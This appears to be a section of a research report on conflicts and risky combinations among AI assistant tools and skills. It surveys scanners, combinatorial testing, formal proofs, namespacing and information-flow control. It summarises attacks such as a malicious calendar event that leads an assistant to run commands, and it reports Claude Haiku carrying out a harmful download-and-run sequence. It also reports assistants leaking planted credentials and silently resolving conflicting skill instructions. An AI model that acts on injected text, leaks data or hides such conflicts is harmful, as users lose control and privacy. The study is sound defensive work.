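An assistant with two skills can have the forbidden combination even if neither skill has it alone. Of 1,520 skills from ClawHub, 651 passed the test individually. These make 211,575 pairs, and a program flagged 47,075 of them, or 22 per cent.

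Most of the flags were false alarms, because the program recognised capabilities by searching for patterns in the text. A human reviewer, with help from two AI models, examined 200 of the flagged combinations. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18 per cent of the flags, and about 4 per cent of all the pairs, were real risks. Someone who installed 20 of these skills at random would have 190 pairs, of which about eight would be risky.

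A risky pair does not always lead to harm. The researchers directly asked three Claude models to carry out a harmful sequence of downloading a program and running it. Haiku 4.5 made the download call in all 39 trials and went on to the run step in 36, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. When the same request was tested with different sets of skills, the models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. A harness that can already run commands doesn't need a skill for this, so the model matters more than the combination for such direct requests. The combination mattered a great deal for Xie and colleagues' neutral requests, which did not spell out a harmful sequence.

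Labels on individual tools have the same limitation as scans. An MCP server can, for example, label a tool as read-only. According to the protocol's blog, such a label can't show the harness what other tools are in the session, and a dishonest server can lie. Draft proposals would add labels for untrusted content and sensitive data, so that the harness could recognise when a session combines them.

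Scanning a set of skills together is an obvious improvement, but it can still miss a change in risk. Zheng and colleagues used a Cisco scanner that also looks for problems across skills. It reported one high-severity risk of data passing between skills in each of the four original pools. It reported the same number of high-severity risks after the researchers added their skills, even though violations rose with every model in every harness.

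## Testing AI tools in combination

Scans of single packages miss failures that occur only when tools are combined, so somebody has to test the tools together. Telephone engineers did this before release by filtering out harmless pairs of features and checking the rest against written properties. This kind of check requires a specification of what each part must do, and nobody has one for the model in an AI assistant.

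### A part without a specification

With a specification, an engineer can determine whether an output is correct for any input. Kästner and colleagues use tax software as an example. One component calculates income, another calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each component against the tax rules and find the faulty one. If every component is correct for its own inputs, the return is correct too.

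Learned components don't combine in this way. Kästner and colleagues describe a system that writes captions for pictures using three separately trained models. One lists the objects in the picture, another writes 500 plausible sentences with those words, and the last picks the sentence that fits best. For one picture the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the new caption was worse because it described a person who was not in the picture.

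Kästner and colleagues see this as an extreme form of something engineers already handle. Most software libraries are documented in informal text that leaves out side effects, and people build on them anyway. Even an exact description may not be enough. In the blogging program WordPress, for example, one plugin replaces the marker "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and another replaces the characters ":]" with a smiley. Readers get the report only if the weather plugin runs first. Otherwise, the smiley plugin replaces the end of the marker, and readers get "[:weather" followed by a smiley.

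Each of the two plugins passes its own tests, and a better description of either would not help much. If both developers assume that their plugin receives the user's original post, nobody can run one after the other. If each developer has to allow for any change another plugin might have made, they can't promise anything about the post.

For AI tools, the missing specification is mostly a problem with the model. A calendar tool can have an exact description, and its developer can test whether it moves an event. The model that decides whether to call the tool has no such description, and it may decide differently in the next run. So the telephone test, which asked whether a property always holds, has to become a question about frequency. Let p(φ1 | F1) be the share of runs in which property φ1 holds when only F1 is installed. Then F2 interacts with F1 if

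p(φ1 | F1 + F2) ≠ p(φ1 | F1).

A model checker could show that two telephone features interact by finding a single counterexample. With AI tools, a tester has to estimate two rates, which takes many runs for every pair, so it matters even more to test only the pairs that could interact.

### Keeping only the pairs that can meet

Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter reduced each service to a short equation. The equivalent for an AI tool is a list of its inputs, its outputs, what it changes and what it has permission to do. Two tools can interact if one could use the other's output, both change the same thing, or both could answer the same request.

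Zheng and colleagues made such lists to choose the skill combinations for their controlled tests. They listed operations instead of whole skills because a skill that reads some data and sends some data does not necessarily send the data it read. For each operation, they recorded the inputs, outputs, permissions, side effects and any approval required. They also assigned it one or more of six roles: reading, transforming, assessing, sending information out, changing stored records and running code. The last three are the ones that can do damage. The researchers kept combinations in which the skills had related business purposes and one operation could use another's result.

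The list is easy to make if tool developers supply it. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. But the hints are optional, and by default the protocol treats a tool without them as destructive and open to the outside world. A filter that follows this default would keep nearly every pair of unlabelled tools. A dishonest server can also supply false hints.

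A scanner can work out the labels itself. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, released a preview of one that builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls and looks for dangerous ones, which it calls toxic flows. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines two:

- **Data leak:** the tools together supply the lethal trifecta of outsiders' text, private data and a way to send information out.
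- **Destructive:** one tool brings in text from outsiders, and one can do something irreversible, such as deleting a file or sending money.

The Google Calendar case fits the destructive pattern because the calendar connector brought in a stranger's text and Desktop Commander could run any command. A user who scanned both together could have been warned before anyone wrote the malicious event. The leak of the candidate's salary limit fits neither pattern, because the limit reached the recruiter without any text from an outsider. The patterns describe attacks, so the scanner does not check for tools that leak information by accident.

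The scanner is now Snyk's *Agent Scan*, which finds the MCP servers and skills installed on a computer and covers assistants such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It retrieves the descriptions of MCP servers' tools, and has to start local servers to do so. Retrieving descriptions is quick, but a description may not list everything the tool can do. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives the example of a server that advertises file search but can also run commands, and notes that MCP provides no way to detect this.

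An alternative is to read the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a program that does this and tests it on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The program detected both servers written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which its code reader could not yet analyse properly. It detected all nine when the researchers ran the servers in a sandbox and watched their behaviour. Tsang and Magill did something similar with old telephone software, running each feature alone and storing a record of what it did.

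Microsoft's MCP Interviewer also runs tools to collect information about them. It lists a server's tools and has a model write a plan that calls each one at least once. In the survey of 1,470 servers, GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that servers had returned as normal were error messages. A list based on what tools declare about their output would have been wrong for more than half of those results. The Interviewer examines one server at a time, so a tester would still need to compare the lists from different servers.

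Filters can discard a large share of the pairs. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 370 of 1,360 MCP servers, or 27.2 per cent, had at least one tool that could contribute to data theft. A user with 15 connectors chosen at random would have about four such servers, leaving six pairs to test instead of 105. The reduction would probably be smaller in practice, because people tend to connect their mailboxes, files and browsers, which are the services that matter for data theft.

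That filter also doesn't help find pairs of skills that do the same job, since neither skill needs to pass anything to the other. To find such pairs, Yan and colleagues started with 822,109 pairs of similar skills, had an AI model judge whether the skills in each of 3,754 sampled pairs did the same job, and ran 312 of the pairs it confirmed. *SkillFusion*, a system for merging skills, also examines only selected pairs of instructions. A tester looking for both kinds of failure has to keep every pair that either filter selects.

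Kolberg and Magill checked the configurations that their program had discarded, and people testing AI tools have more reason to do so. Telephone services passed each other only telephone numbers and a few signals. An AI model can turn the output of almost any tool into the input of another, so two tools can interact even if their declared formats have nothing in common.

### Adding and removing one extension at a time

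After filtering, somebody has to run the combinations. Microsoft's guide to conflicts between extensions gives developers a simple procedure:

1. Run a set of tasks with no extensions and record the results.
2. Add extension A and run the tasks again, then add B, then C, recording the change each time.
3. If the results get worse after adding C, run A with C, B with C, and C alone.

If C helps by itself but does harm alongside A, the two conflict, and the remedy is to change their descriptions or instructions. If C does harm whenever the total number of extensions passes a threshold, the context window is too full, and the remedy is to shorten or remove something.

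With 15 extensions, the adding stage needs only 16 configurations, including the one with none. But it tests only one of the many possible orders, and results can improve even when extensions conflict. Suppose C alone raises the share of completed tasks by 12 percentage points, but its conflict with A lowers the share by 8. Adding C then raises the share by 4 points, and nobody investigates. Microsoft's guide therefore recommends comparing the gain from the whole set with the gains from each extension alone. In its invented example, one extension adds 15 points and another 12, but together they add only 10.

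What testers measure also matters, because a count of completed tasks would have missed the broken ban on git changes in Yan and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft's procedure also lacks that experiment's control with an unrelated skill, which would let a tester distinguish a conflict between two particular skills from the effects of a crowded context window without searching for the threshold.

### How many runs a test needs

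The larger cost comes from the model's variation between runs. If a combination fails in a share p of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A tester needs 299 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. Fifteen connectors make 105 pairs, so testing every pair this way on a single task takes 31,395 runs.

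In Yan and colleagues' study, 6,368 runs took 542 hours of agent time, or about five minutes each. The researchers put the price of their full design at about $5,550, or roughly a dollar a run. At those rates, the 31,395 runs would cost around $30,000 and take about 2,700 hours of agent time, although many could run at once. The study used programming tasks, and a request to move a meeting would cost less.

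Few researchers run close to 299 trials per condition. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often coding agents use a skill when similar ones are available, runs ten. Ten trials are enough to notice a skill that the model almost never uses, but they have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. A failure has to occur in about 26 per cent of runs for ten trials to have a 95 per cent chance of showing it.

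Running the tools together 299 times can show that a failure happens, but to show that the combination causes it, the tester also needs runs with each tool alone. Suppose one tool alone fails in 1 per cent of runs and the pair fails in 3 per cent. By the usual approximation, a tester needs about 770 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Repeating one request measures only how much the model varies, so the tester must also vary the wording, because a conflict may appear only when a user words the request differently.

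Filtering out pairs before testing reduces these figures proportionally. The program described in *When Safe Skills Collide*, which searched skills for risky combinations, flagged 22 per cent of pairs. At that rate, 23 of the 105 pairs would need testing, which would take 6,877 runs.

Testers of ordinary software reduce the number of runs further by testing several pairs in each. They use a covering array, a set of configurations in which every combination of two settings occurs at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several programs that generate such arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

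For 15 connectors, seven configurations are enough. One has no connectors. The tester installs each connector in a different set of four of the other six configurations, and there are exactly 15 such sets. Any two connectors then occur together in at least two configurations, and each occurs at least once without the other. The table compares the number of runs for one task.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs for each combination | All 105 pairs | 23 pairs after filtering | Seven configurations |
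|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,045 | 667 | 203 |
| 1% | 299 | 31,395 | 6,877 | 2,093 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 314,475 | 68,885 | 20,965 |

Testing only seven configurations works less well for AI tools than for ordinary software. Six of them have ten connectors installed, and therefore 45 pairs each. When one fails, the tester still has to work out which pair was responsible, or whether ten connectors were too many for the model. One conflict can also hide another. If the model always picks the wrong email tool and stops, the run never reaches the step where the calendar and the task list would have clashed.

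The model may also ignore the pair altogether. Two telephone features on a busy line both respond to the second call, but an assistant with ten connectors may finish the task with one of them. *AgentAssay* (2026) measures this problem with tool coverage, the number of tools the agent used across all the tests divided by the number available. A tool called once with a trivial input counts in full. To measure coverage of combinations, a tester would have to count the pairs of tools used in the same run, and write a task for each pair that never occurs.

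Testing tools in pairs can't find a failure that needs three tools, such as data theft when each part of the lethal trifecta comes from a different tool. Fifteen connectors make 455 groups of three, and testing each group 299 times would take about 136,000 runs. Pair tests also miss failures caused by a full context window, because any two tools may leave plenty of room when all fifteen do not.

### Properties that should hold whatever else is installed

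A tester also needs to recognise failures, preferably without a person reading thousands of transcripts. Kästner and colleagues suggest that each plugin should come with a test of something that must stay true whatever else is installed. The weather plugin's test would check that a post containing the marker ends up showing the weather. When the smiley plugin is active and runs first, this test fails and exposes the interaction, although the person who wrote the test had never heard of the smiley plugin.

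The same idea works for many skills. The skill that forbids changes to git, for example, could come with a short program that records the state of git before and after a run and reports any difference. Yan and colleagues' core functions are close to such tests, because the researchers fixed the list before any run and made sure that the agent's output would show whether each function held. But they had to derive the functions themselves, because each skill's requirements are mixed in with examples and general advice.

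Some properties apply to a whole set of tools. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested one of them, that credentials stay where they belong. The study connected an assistant to eight MCP servers, including a file system, a database, a browser and a command line, and planted fake passwords and access keys in the workspace, with no attacker involved. The main check was a search for the planted strings in what the assistant later wrote, ran or sent. In one type of task, the assistant reads a configuration file and writes a script to install the software, and the script may contain the key.

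Five models completed 723 runs each. In tasks that the assistant could have finished without copying a credential, between 11.5 and 41.3 per cent of runs broke the rule, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the rate ranged from zero to 74.4 per cent across nine routes, and most violations involved data that came through the browser. A tester with a limited budget could use results like these to decide which routes to test most.

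The researchers varied the contents of the workspace instead of the set of servers, and on some routes the assistant read from and wrote to the same file system. The rates therefore include leaks that a single-server test could have found. An exact-string search also misses anything the model rephrases, such as a salary limit that becomes "up to about ninety thousand".

Judging whether a leak broke the rule was harder than finding it. An assistant told to copy everything has to copy the credentials too, so the researchers had to decide whether each of the 147 tasks required the credentials. Two other people later made the same decisions independently, and they agreed on 138. The winners of the first telephone contest had a similar difficulty, and most of their errors came from the wording of properties.

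### What a mechanical proof can cover

Tests estimate how often a failure occurs, but some failures are too serious to accept even at a low rate. In 2026 several researchers tried to prove properties of AI tools mechanically, as Holzmann and Smith had done for Lucent's call-processing software.

The simplest proofs concern one skill. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a skill should carry a proof that a program can recheck, showing that the skill never exceeds its declared permissions. The paper demonstrates the method on a sample skill. Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, assigns each skill one of four levels of access to a resource: none, read, write or administer. If it reports a skill as safe, the skill can't exceed its declared permissions within the program's model of skills.

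SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, and its published scores imply that it missed 20 of 270 malicious ones. The misses are consistent with Bhardwaj's proof, since a malicious skill may stay within the permissions it declares or work in ways that the model of skills leaves out. Bhardwaj also reports that tracing the flow of information inside each skill found nothing that a search for known patterns had missed. Neither Metere's proof nor Bhardwaj's rules out harm from a combination of skills that each keep to their permissions.

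Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general proof that two abilities can each be harmless alone but together make a forbidden outcome possible. Spera uses rules with several conditions, because a graph with arrows from one ability to another can't express this. Each arrow in such a graph means that the first ability is sufficient for the second. He acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new.

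His method of checking a set of tools is more useful than the theorem. The program lists the abilities of the installed tools, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, adds the results to the list, and repeats until nothing new appears. If the forbidden outcome is not on the final list, no sequence of calls can reach it under those rules. The calculation is fast and handles outcomes that need three or more tools.

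Adding a tool in this scheme never removes an ability, so if the full set of 15 connectors is safe, all 32,768 of its subsets are too. One check of the full set therefore covers what is possible with every combination of tools, which Invariant Labs argues must be considered to secure an agent. Testing the model's behaviour with the full set doesn't cover the subsets, because a new tool can make the model stop using an old one, just as call waiting removed the busy signal that automatic callback needed.

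The check is only as good as its rules, which somebody has to write. It will also flag many useful sets of tools, since an assistant that can read web pages and read and send email already meets the conditions for data theft. Spera found that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks had a step that depended on several earlier results at once. This supports his use of rules with several conditions but does not show how many of the tasks were dangerous.

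A proof can also cover the order of calls. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, who include Kästner and Kang, use the example of an assistant that resolves conflicts in a calendar. It can list events, change an event and send email. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the assistant moves the meeting, and its email to the colleagues gives the reason. The researchers wrote two rules to prevent this kind of failure while keeping everyone informed:

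- An email must not contain anything private to people other than its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the assistant must send one email to every attendee.

They described the tools, the messages and the labels on the data in Alloy, a language for modelling software, whose analyser searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that leaked private data, but with them it found none, and the assistant could still move the meeting and tell people about it.

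The proof uses a very simple model of the assistant in which any call may follow any other, so the result holds however badly the language model chooses, provided that a separate program blocks the forbidden calls. The researchers had not yet built that program. The proof also depends on somebody having labelled the appointment as private, and MCP doesn't require such labels. Doshi and colleagues propose making them compulsory. They restrict their method to assistants with one narrow job, because they think the requirements of a general one are too hard to write down.

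Qin Liu's *λ_A* (2026) deals with the program around the model. It defines a small formal language for agents in which a call to the model is an oracle, a step that returns an answer of the right type without specifying how. A proof checker confirmed 42 theorems about the language, including that an agent loop with a fixed step limit always ends. Liu also derived a program that looks for structural errors in agents' settings, and it flagged 94.1 per cent of 835 real configurations as incomplete. When it read only the settings files, just 54 per cent of its warnings were correct, because much of the seemingly missing structure was in the accompanying code. When it read both, 96 to 100 per cent were correct on a sample of 175.

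None of these proofs cover the model's judgement. They can establish that an assistant will never send a file labelled private to an outsider and that its loop will stop, but not that it will choose the git skill the user installed over a similar one, or that a summary will keep the remark about a salary limit. Proofs that combining secure parts produces a secure whole are also missing, and *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls them an open theoretical challenge.

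A proof about calls can also miss what a tool does internally. In the example of Priya's meeting, the calendar connector emails the guests whenever an event changes. Under Doshi and colleagues' second rule, the assistant would change the event and send Priya one email, and the analyser would find no violation. Priya would still get two messages, because the connector would email her too, and the analyser would miss that email because it is not a call that the assistant makes. To find the duplicate, somebody would have to list the connector's email as a side effect.

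## Resolving conflicts between AI tools

Once a tester knows that Priya will get two emails about the same meeting, somebody has to decide which one the assistant shouldn't send. A telephone company could settle such conflicts between features on its own switches. The calendar connector and the skill have different authors who can't edit each other's work, so the maker of the harness, the user or the model has to decide.

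### Names, order and rank

The easiest conflict to resolve is between two tools with the same name. It resembles the conflict between two telephone services that gave the "#" key different meanings, and the remedy is to provide more signals. Under the current MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), a tool's name should be unique within its own server, but two servers may each offer a tool called "search". An assistant that connects to both should tell them apart itself, for example by putting a server identifier in front of each tool's name. The identifier shouldn't be the name that the server gives itself, because several servers may use the same one.

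Claude Code follows this scheme. Anthropic documents the format as "mcp__github__list_issues", where the middle part is the name the user gave the server when registering it, so the server's author doesn't control it. Cloudflare's client uses an identifier that it generates or that the developer supplies. Other software was slower to adopt prefixes. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for developers, raised an error when two servers shared a tool name, according to Microsoft's 2025 survey. In April 2026, Vaughan reported in *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* that a change adding namespaces to OpenAI's coding assistant was still under review.

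With an error, the developer at least learns of the clash. In *How response api dealing with two mcp with different server_label*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes connecting two servers that had a tool of the same name. The model only called the tool on the server listed first. This is in effect a precedence order like those in telephone networks, except that the user had to discover it by experiment. It was one person's test, and the user asked OpenAI to confirm the behaviour.

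Prefixes also count toward the length limit on tool names. MCP allows names of up to 128 characters, but a user in another forum thread, *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, reports that OpenAI's interface rejected a 66-character name because its limit was 64. A prefix such as "mcp__github__" takes up 13 of those 64 characters.

In 2025 Microsoft urged the protocol's developers to add formal namespaces, which could also be arranged in a hierarchy so that a model picks a category before a tool. The July 2026 specification still leaves namespacing to each assistant. Formal namespaces would keep the harness from confusing two tools, but a model offered "mcp__brave__search" and "mcp__tavily__search" would still have two tools for the same job and no sign of which one the user prefers.

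Ranking instructions by their source can settle some conflicts that names cannot. In Bocovich and Atlee's rule for cars, the driver's acceleration requests outranked those from safety features, which outranked the rest. The Instruction Hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues (2024) applies a similar idea to language models. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups it with other methods that use training or separate channels to separate privileged instructions from untrusted data. With these methods, the user's request counts for more than text that a tool returns.

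Such a ranking would help with the malicious calendar event, because a stranger's text should never outrank the user. But a model trained to follow a ranking may still break it. The ranking also doesn't help when one user has installed two conflicting skills, since both have the same rank.

### Keeping connectors apart

MCP separates connectors from one another. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The host, the application that runs the assistant, controls any interaction between them. Similarly, each box in DFC had to do its job without help from the others.

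Isolation also works well in other software. Kästner and colleagues describe how Android keeps apps from reading each other's files and screen output. Apps can exchange only certain messages in certain formats, and the operating system can inspect, change or block them. WordPress gives plugins separate parts of a page to change, such as the post or the links in the header, so plugins that work on different parts don't interfere with each other. Kästner and colleagues add that people rarely want full isolation, because components often need to work together.

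MCP servers are isolated from each other, but their outputs share the model's context window. The calendar server can't read the email server's data, but the model reads the output of both and can copy text from one into a call to the other. In the LayerX attack, a calendar event led to code execution this way. Isolation can also prevent useful coordination. The calendar connector can't detect that a skill is about to write to Priya, so its author can't program it to hold back its own email.

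### Merging skills in advance

Skills can't be isolated from each other in this way, because the model reads them together as instructions for the same task. *SkillFusion* is a program that resolves conflicts between skills by merging them into one before the assistant starts work. Off-line methods for telephone features also resolved conflicts in advance.

The program looks for three kinds of interaction. In a hard conflict, two instructions demand incompatible actions at the same point. In a soft conflict, two preferences compete, such as concise code and extensive comments. Redundancy means that two skills contain overlapping requirements. The program works as follows:

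1. A language model splits each skill into minimal requirements, including those implied by its scripts. It gives each one a type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and a scope, meaning the circumstances in which it applies.
2. A filter keeps pairs of requirements from different skills if they have the same type and overlapping scopes. It also takes back a rejected pair if a type or scope is uncertain, if either requirement applies everywhere, or if the two are very similar in meaning.
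3. The model labels each remaining pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible. When its confidence is below 0.65, it judges the pair again with a prompt that asks it to be sceptical.
4. The model resolves each interaction according to its label and writes the merged skill.

For a hard conflict, the program looks for a condition that separates the two scopes. For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends the openpyxl library for editing formulas, and another allows only Python's standard library for auditing workbooks. The merged skill can use openpyxl for editing and the standard library for auditing. This resembles Bredereke's specification, in which separating two kinds of forwarding removed a conflict. If no such condition exists, the program gives one instruction explicit priority and keeps the other as a fallback. For a soft conflict, it writes a common wording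 and checks it against both originals. If the wording fails this check, the program separates the scopes or sets a priority instead. When two requirements are redundant, it keeps the more specific one.

The researchers tested the program on three sets of five public skills, each with its own benchmark. The gain in the table is the increase in the share of tasks completed over the strongest rewriting baseline, in which a model merges the skills freely, then criticises and revises the result.

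| Skills for | Requirements | Possible pairs | Pairs kept by the filter | Hard conflicts | Soft conflicts | Redundant pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 160 | 9,488 | 1,800 (19.0%) | 3 | 190 | 10 | 4.8 points |
| Web browsing | 78 | 2,391 | 420 (17.6%) | 3 | 37 | 10 | 4.0 points |
| Software engineering | 108 | 4,604 | 360 (7.8%) | 1 | 12 | 17 | 3.8 points |

The benchmarks had 400, 812 and 500 tasks, and the researchers ran each three times. All three gains are statistically significant, although the interval for software engineering runs from 1.3 to 6.3 points. On the spreadsheet tasks, simply joining the skills' texts together did worse than using no skill. Compared with the best single skill, chosen for each task with hindsight, the merged skill did better on spreadsheets and web browsing but worse on software engineering.

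Merging skills helps more as the number of requirements grows. On 164 short programming problems with four artificial skills, raising the total number of requirements from 20 to 140 cut the success rate from 70.6 to 27.9 per cent with unmerged skills, and from 82.5 to 70.8 per cent with merged skills.

The filter is important because the program tries to resolve every conflict it detects. People had labelled 300 pairs of requirements, 60 of them as incompatible. The program missed 24 of the 60 without the step that takes back rejected pairs, and 10 with it. When the researchers removed the filter, the program missed only 5, but its false alarms rose from 9 to 24 and the merged skills kept fewer of the original requirements. These false alarms can change an instruction that was working, whereas a false alarm from Kolberg and Magill's telephone filter only took up some of an engineer's time.

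Even with the full method, the three merged skills lost 22 of the 346 original requirements, by the researchers' count. Merging also costs roughly 1.8 times as much as the rewriting baseline, though users pay this only once for each set of skills. The researchers acknowledge that the program relies on a language model's judgement and mostly compares requirements in pairs, so it can miss a conflict that arises only among three. They tested only fixed sets of skills, and their confidence intervals do not include the variation from compiling the same skills again.

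When the program has to prioritise between instructions, its prompt lets it favour whichever gives more correct results in that kind of work, which may not be what the user wants. Somebody who installed the "checkpoint" skill because it never changes git would want that ban to take priority, even if committing the work is more common.

### Tracking where data came from

A merged skill can't prevent the leak of the candidate's salary limit, because the leak depends on the data the assistant handles in a particular run. Information-flow control, an established technique in computer security, labels data and checks the labels before the harness carries out a consequential call. The checking program sits between the model and the tools, much as a feature manager sat between the features and the telephone lines. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025)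 describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

FIDES gives data an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data x and y, only people on both lists may read the result:

readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

where x ⊔ y stands for the combination. Suppose the interview notes are for Ana and Ben, and the candidate's CV is for Ana, Ben and the outside recruiter. A report based on both has the label {Ana, Ben}. If the policy requires every recipient of an email to be on the list, the program blocks the email to the recruiter. It does so even if the summary has dropped the remark about internal use, because the label is separate from the text that the model rewrites. Somebody still has to label the notes in the first place.

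Integrity labels work the same way against the malicious calendar event. The event is untrusted, so once the model has read it, the program won't let the model run a command.

But these rules can also block harmless actions. If the report left out the salary limit, its label would still be {Ana, Ben}, because the program can't tell which inputs the model used. Over a long task, the restrictions add up. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Strict rules can also stop an assistant from following outside documentation or releasing information that the user wants to share. Similarly, when OCS ran after forwarding, it blocked calls to a customer who was visiting a friend.

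FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some data away from the main model. It stores a tool's output in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, so the data reaches the second tool without affecting the label of the model's context. If the model needs information from the data, a separate model with no tools reads it and answers in a fixed format.

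Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. Without the checks, attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, including FIDES. The cost in completed tasks has two parts:

- **Hiding data:** with the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than a basic design that shows the model everything.
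- **Blocking actions:** with the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than the basic design when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with o1. Hiding data therefore won back more tasks than it cost, because fewer legitimate calls failed the checks.

These models date from 2024. The comparison with the basic design doesn't show how many tasks fail because of the checks themselves. One estimate comes from the guard that Zheng and colleagues built, which lowered completion of legitimate tasks by 1.7 percentage points.

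Later work tries to make the labels more precise. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced each output and drops the labels of the others. It removed significantly more unnecessary labels than six of seven alternatives. Under a rule like that of FIDES, which blocks any call that has side effects and carries an untrusted label, none of 34 attack calls got through. However, the method wrongly dropped the labels of a few attack inputs.

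*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well systems detect that data from one place has reached another. On 400 scenarios, FIDES scored 0.522 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false detections, while the researchers' own system, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928. The scenarios include text that influences a decision without appearing in the result, and text that the assistant stores and later retrieves. The comparison favours NeuroTaint, because the researchers designed the benchmark around the cases that motivated their system. NeuroTaint also examines a run only after it has finished, so it can't block a call.

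FIDES has a more basic limit when tools come from many authors, because Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Their threat model excludes tool authors who word a description or name a field so that the model is more likely to choose their tool. It also excludes conflicts between two trusted skills.

### Asking the user

Android's app chooser shows the user all the candidate apps and lets them pick one. AI assistants usually ask the user to approve one particular tool call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that applications ask for confirmation and show a tool's inputs before sending them. These prompts can reveal a data leak, but a user who approves a search with one tool doesn't learn that another search tool was available.

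Frequent prompts also become less useful. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue" and of attackers who manipulate the person giving approval. Developers can also avoid prompts. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, connector tools need explicit permission, but one permission entry can approve every tool on a server. A broader setting approves all connector tools and turns off most other safety prompts. Anthropic advises against using it to approve connector tools. Approval by server is narrower, but it doesn't let developers set a condition that involves two servers, such as "run commands freely unless the assistant has just read a calendar event".

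The burden on the user depends on which conflicts the harness asks about. *SkillFusion* found 203 interacting pairs of requirements in the five spreadsheet skills. Few users would answer 203 questions before editing a spreadsheet, but they might answer three, one for each hard conflict. The harness could then store the answers, as the laboratory telephone system DESK did with its operator's choices. Stored answers would suit a lasting preference between two search tools, but would suit Alice's forwarded calls less well, because the right answer depends on why she turned on forwarding that day.

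### Leaving the choice to the model

If nobody has set a rule and the harness doesn't prompt the user, the model decides how to resolve the conflict. It can use information that no telephone switch had, because users can explain in words what they want. Alice could tell an assistant that she is only borrowing Bob's office. Unlike the negotiating agents in telephone research, a model can also propose compromises that nobody defined beforehand.

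Models do use such information, as they did when Li and colleagues asked them to copy somebody in on an email. Users can also make the choice themselves. According to Anthropic's guide to adding a connector, Claude normally chooses tools by itself, but naming a server in the request guarantees that Claude uses it.

Results are worse when the user's request doesn't settle a conflict between instructions. *SkillFusion* tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 164 programming problems with different kinds of interaction in its context window, running each condition 20 times.

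| Instructions in the context window | Problems solved | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Soft conflict | 77.6% | 81.6% |
| Redundancy | 75.8% | 80.2% |
| Hard conflict | 71.6% | 74.5% |
| All three kinds together | 63.1% | 65.4% |

A stronger model might lose less, but its choice can also change from one run to the next. In Li and colleagues' study, models split their choices between two nearly identical email tools, though the order of the tools may explain part of the split. A merged skill gives the model the same resolution every time, although the model may not follow it.

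The user may never learn that there was a conflict. *SkillFusion* cites ConInstruct, a 2026 study which found that even strong models often follow conflicting instructions only in part, without pointing out the conflict or asking about it. Yan and colleagues found a similar lack of warning when one skill replaced another.

The harness can make some of these choices visible. Claude Code labels each connector call with the server's name, so an attentive user can notice a substitution, but the label doesn't show which tools the model passed over. Anthropic also warns developers to check whether a server has connected before trusting a result, because Claude may use its built-in tools if the server is unavailable.

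### Stopping halfway through a task

Ending a telephone call to resolve a conflict did little harm, because the caller could usually redial. Stopping an AI assistant is riskier because it may already have changed something. Suppose the assistant has moved Thursday's meeting to Friday, and a check then blocks its email to the attendees because the email mentions a medical appointment. The calendar now shows a Friday meeting that the attendees don't know about. Sending a different email or never moving the meeting would have been better.

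Checking each consequential action just before it runs can leave a task half done, because one check may fail after earlier actions have gone through. Marples and Magill's manager avoided the problem by trying each option on copies of the features before any signal reached a telephone. An assistant usually can't do this, because the connector's server may belong to another company that provides no copy for testing. The assistant also can't take back an email it has sent.

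Unfinished work can also stay on a server. MCP has no sessions, so a server that keeps a shopping basket, an open browser page or a database transaction between calls gives the model an identifier to use in later calls. The basket or transaction outlives the connection, so if the assistant stops, the basket stays until it expires, and an open transaction may prevent other programs from changing the same records.

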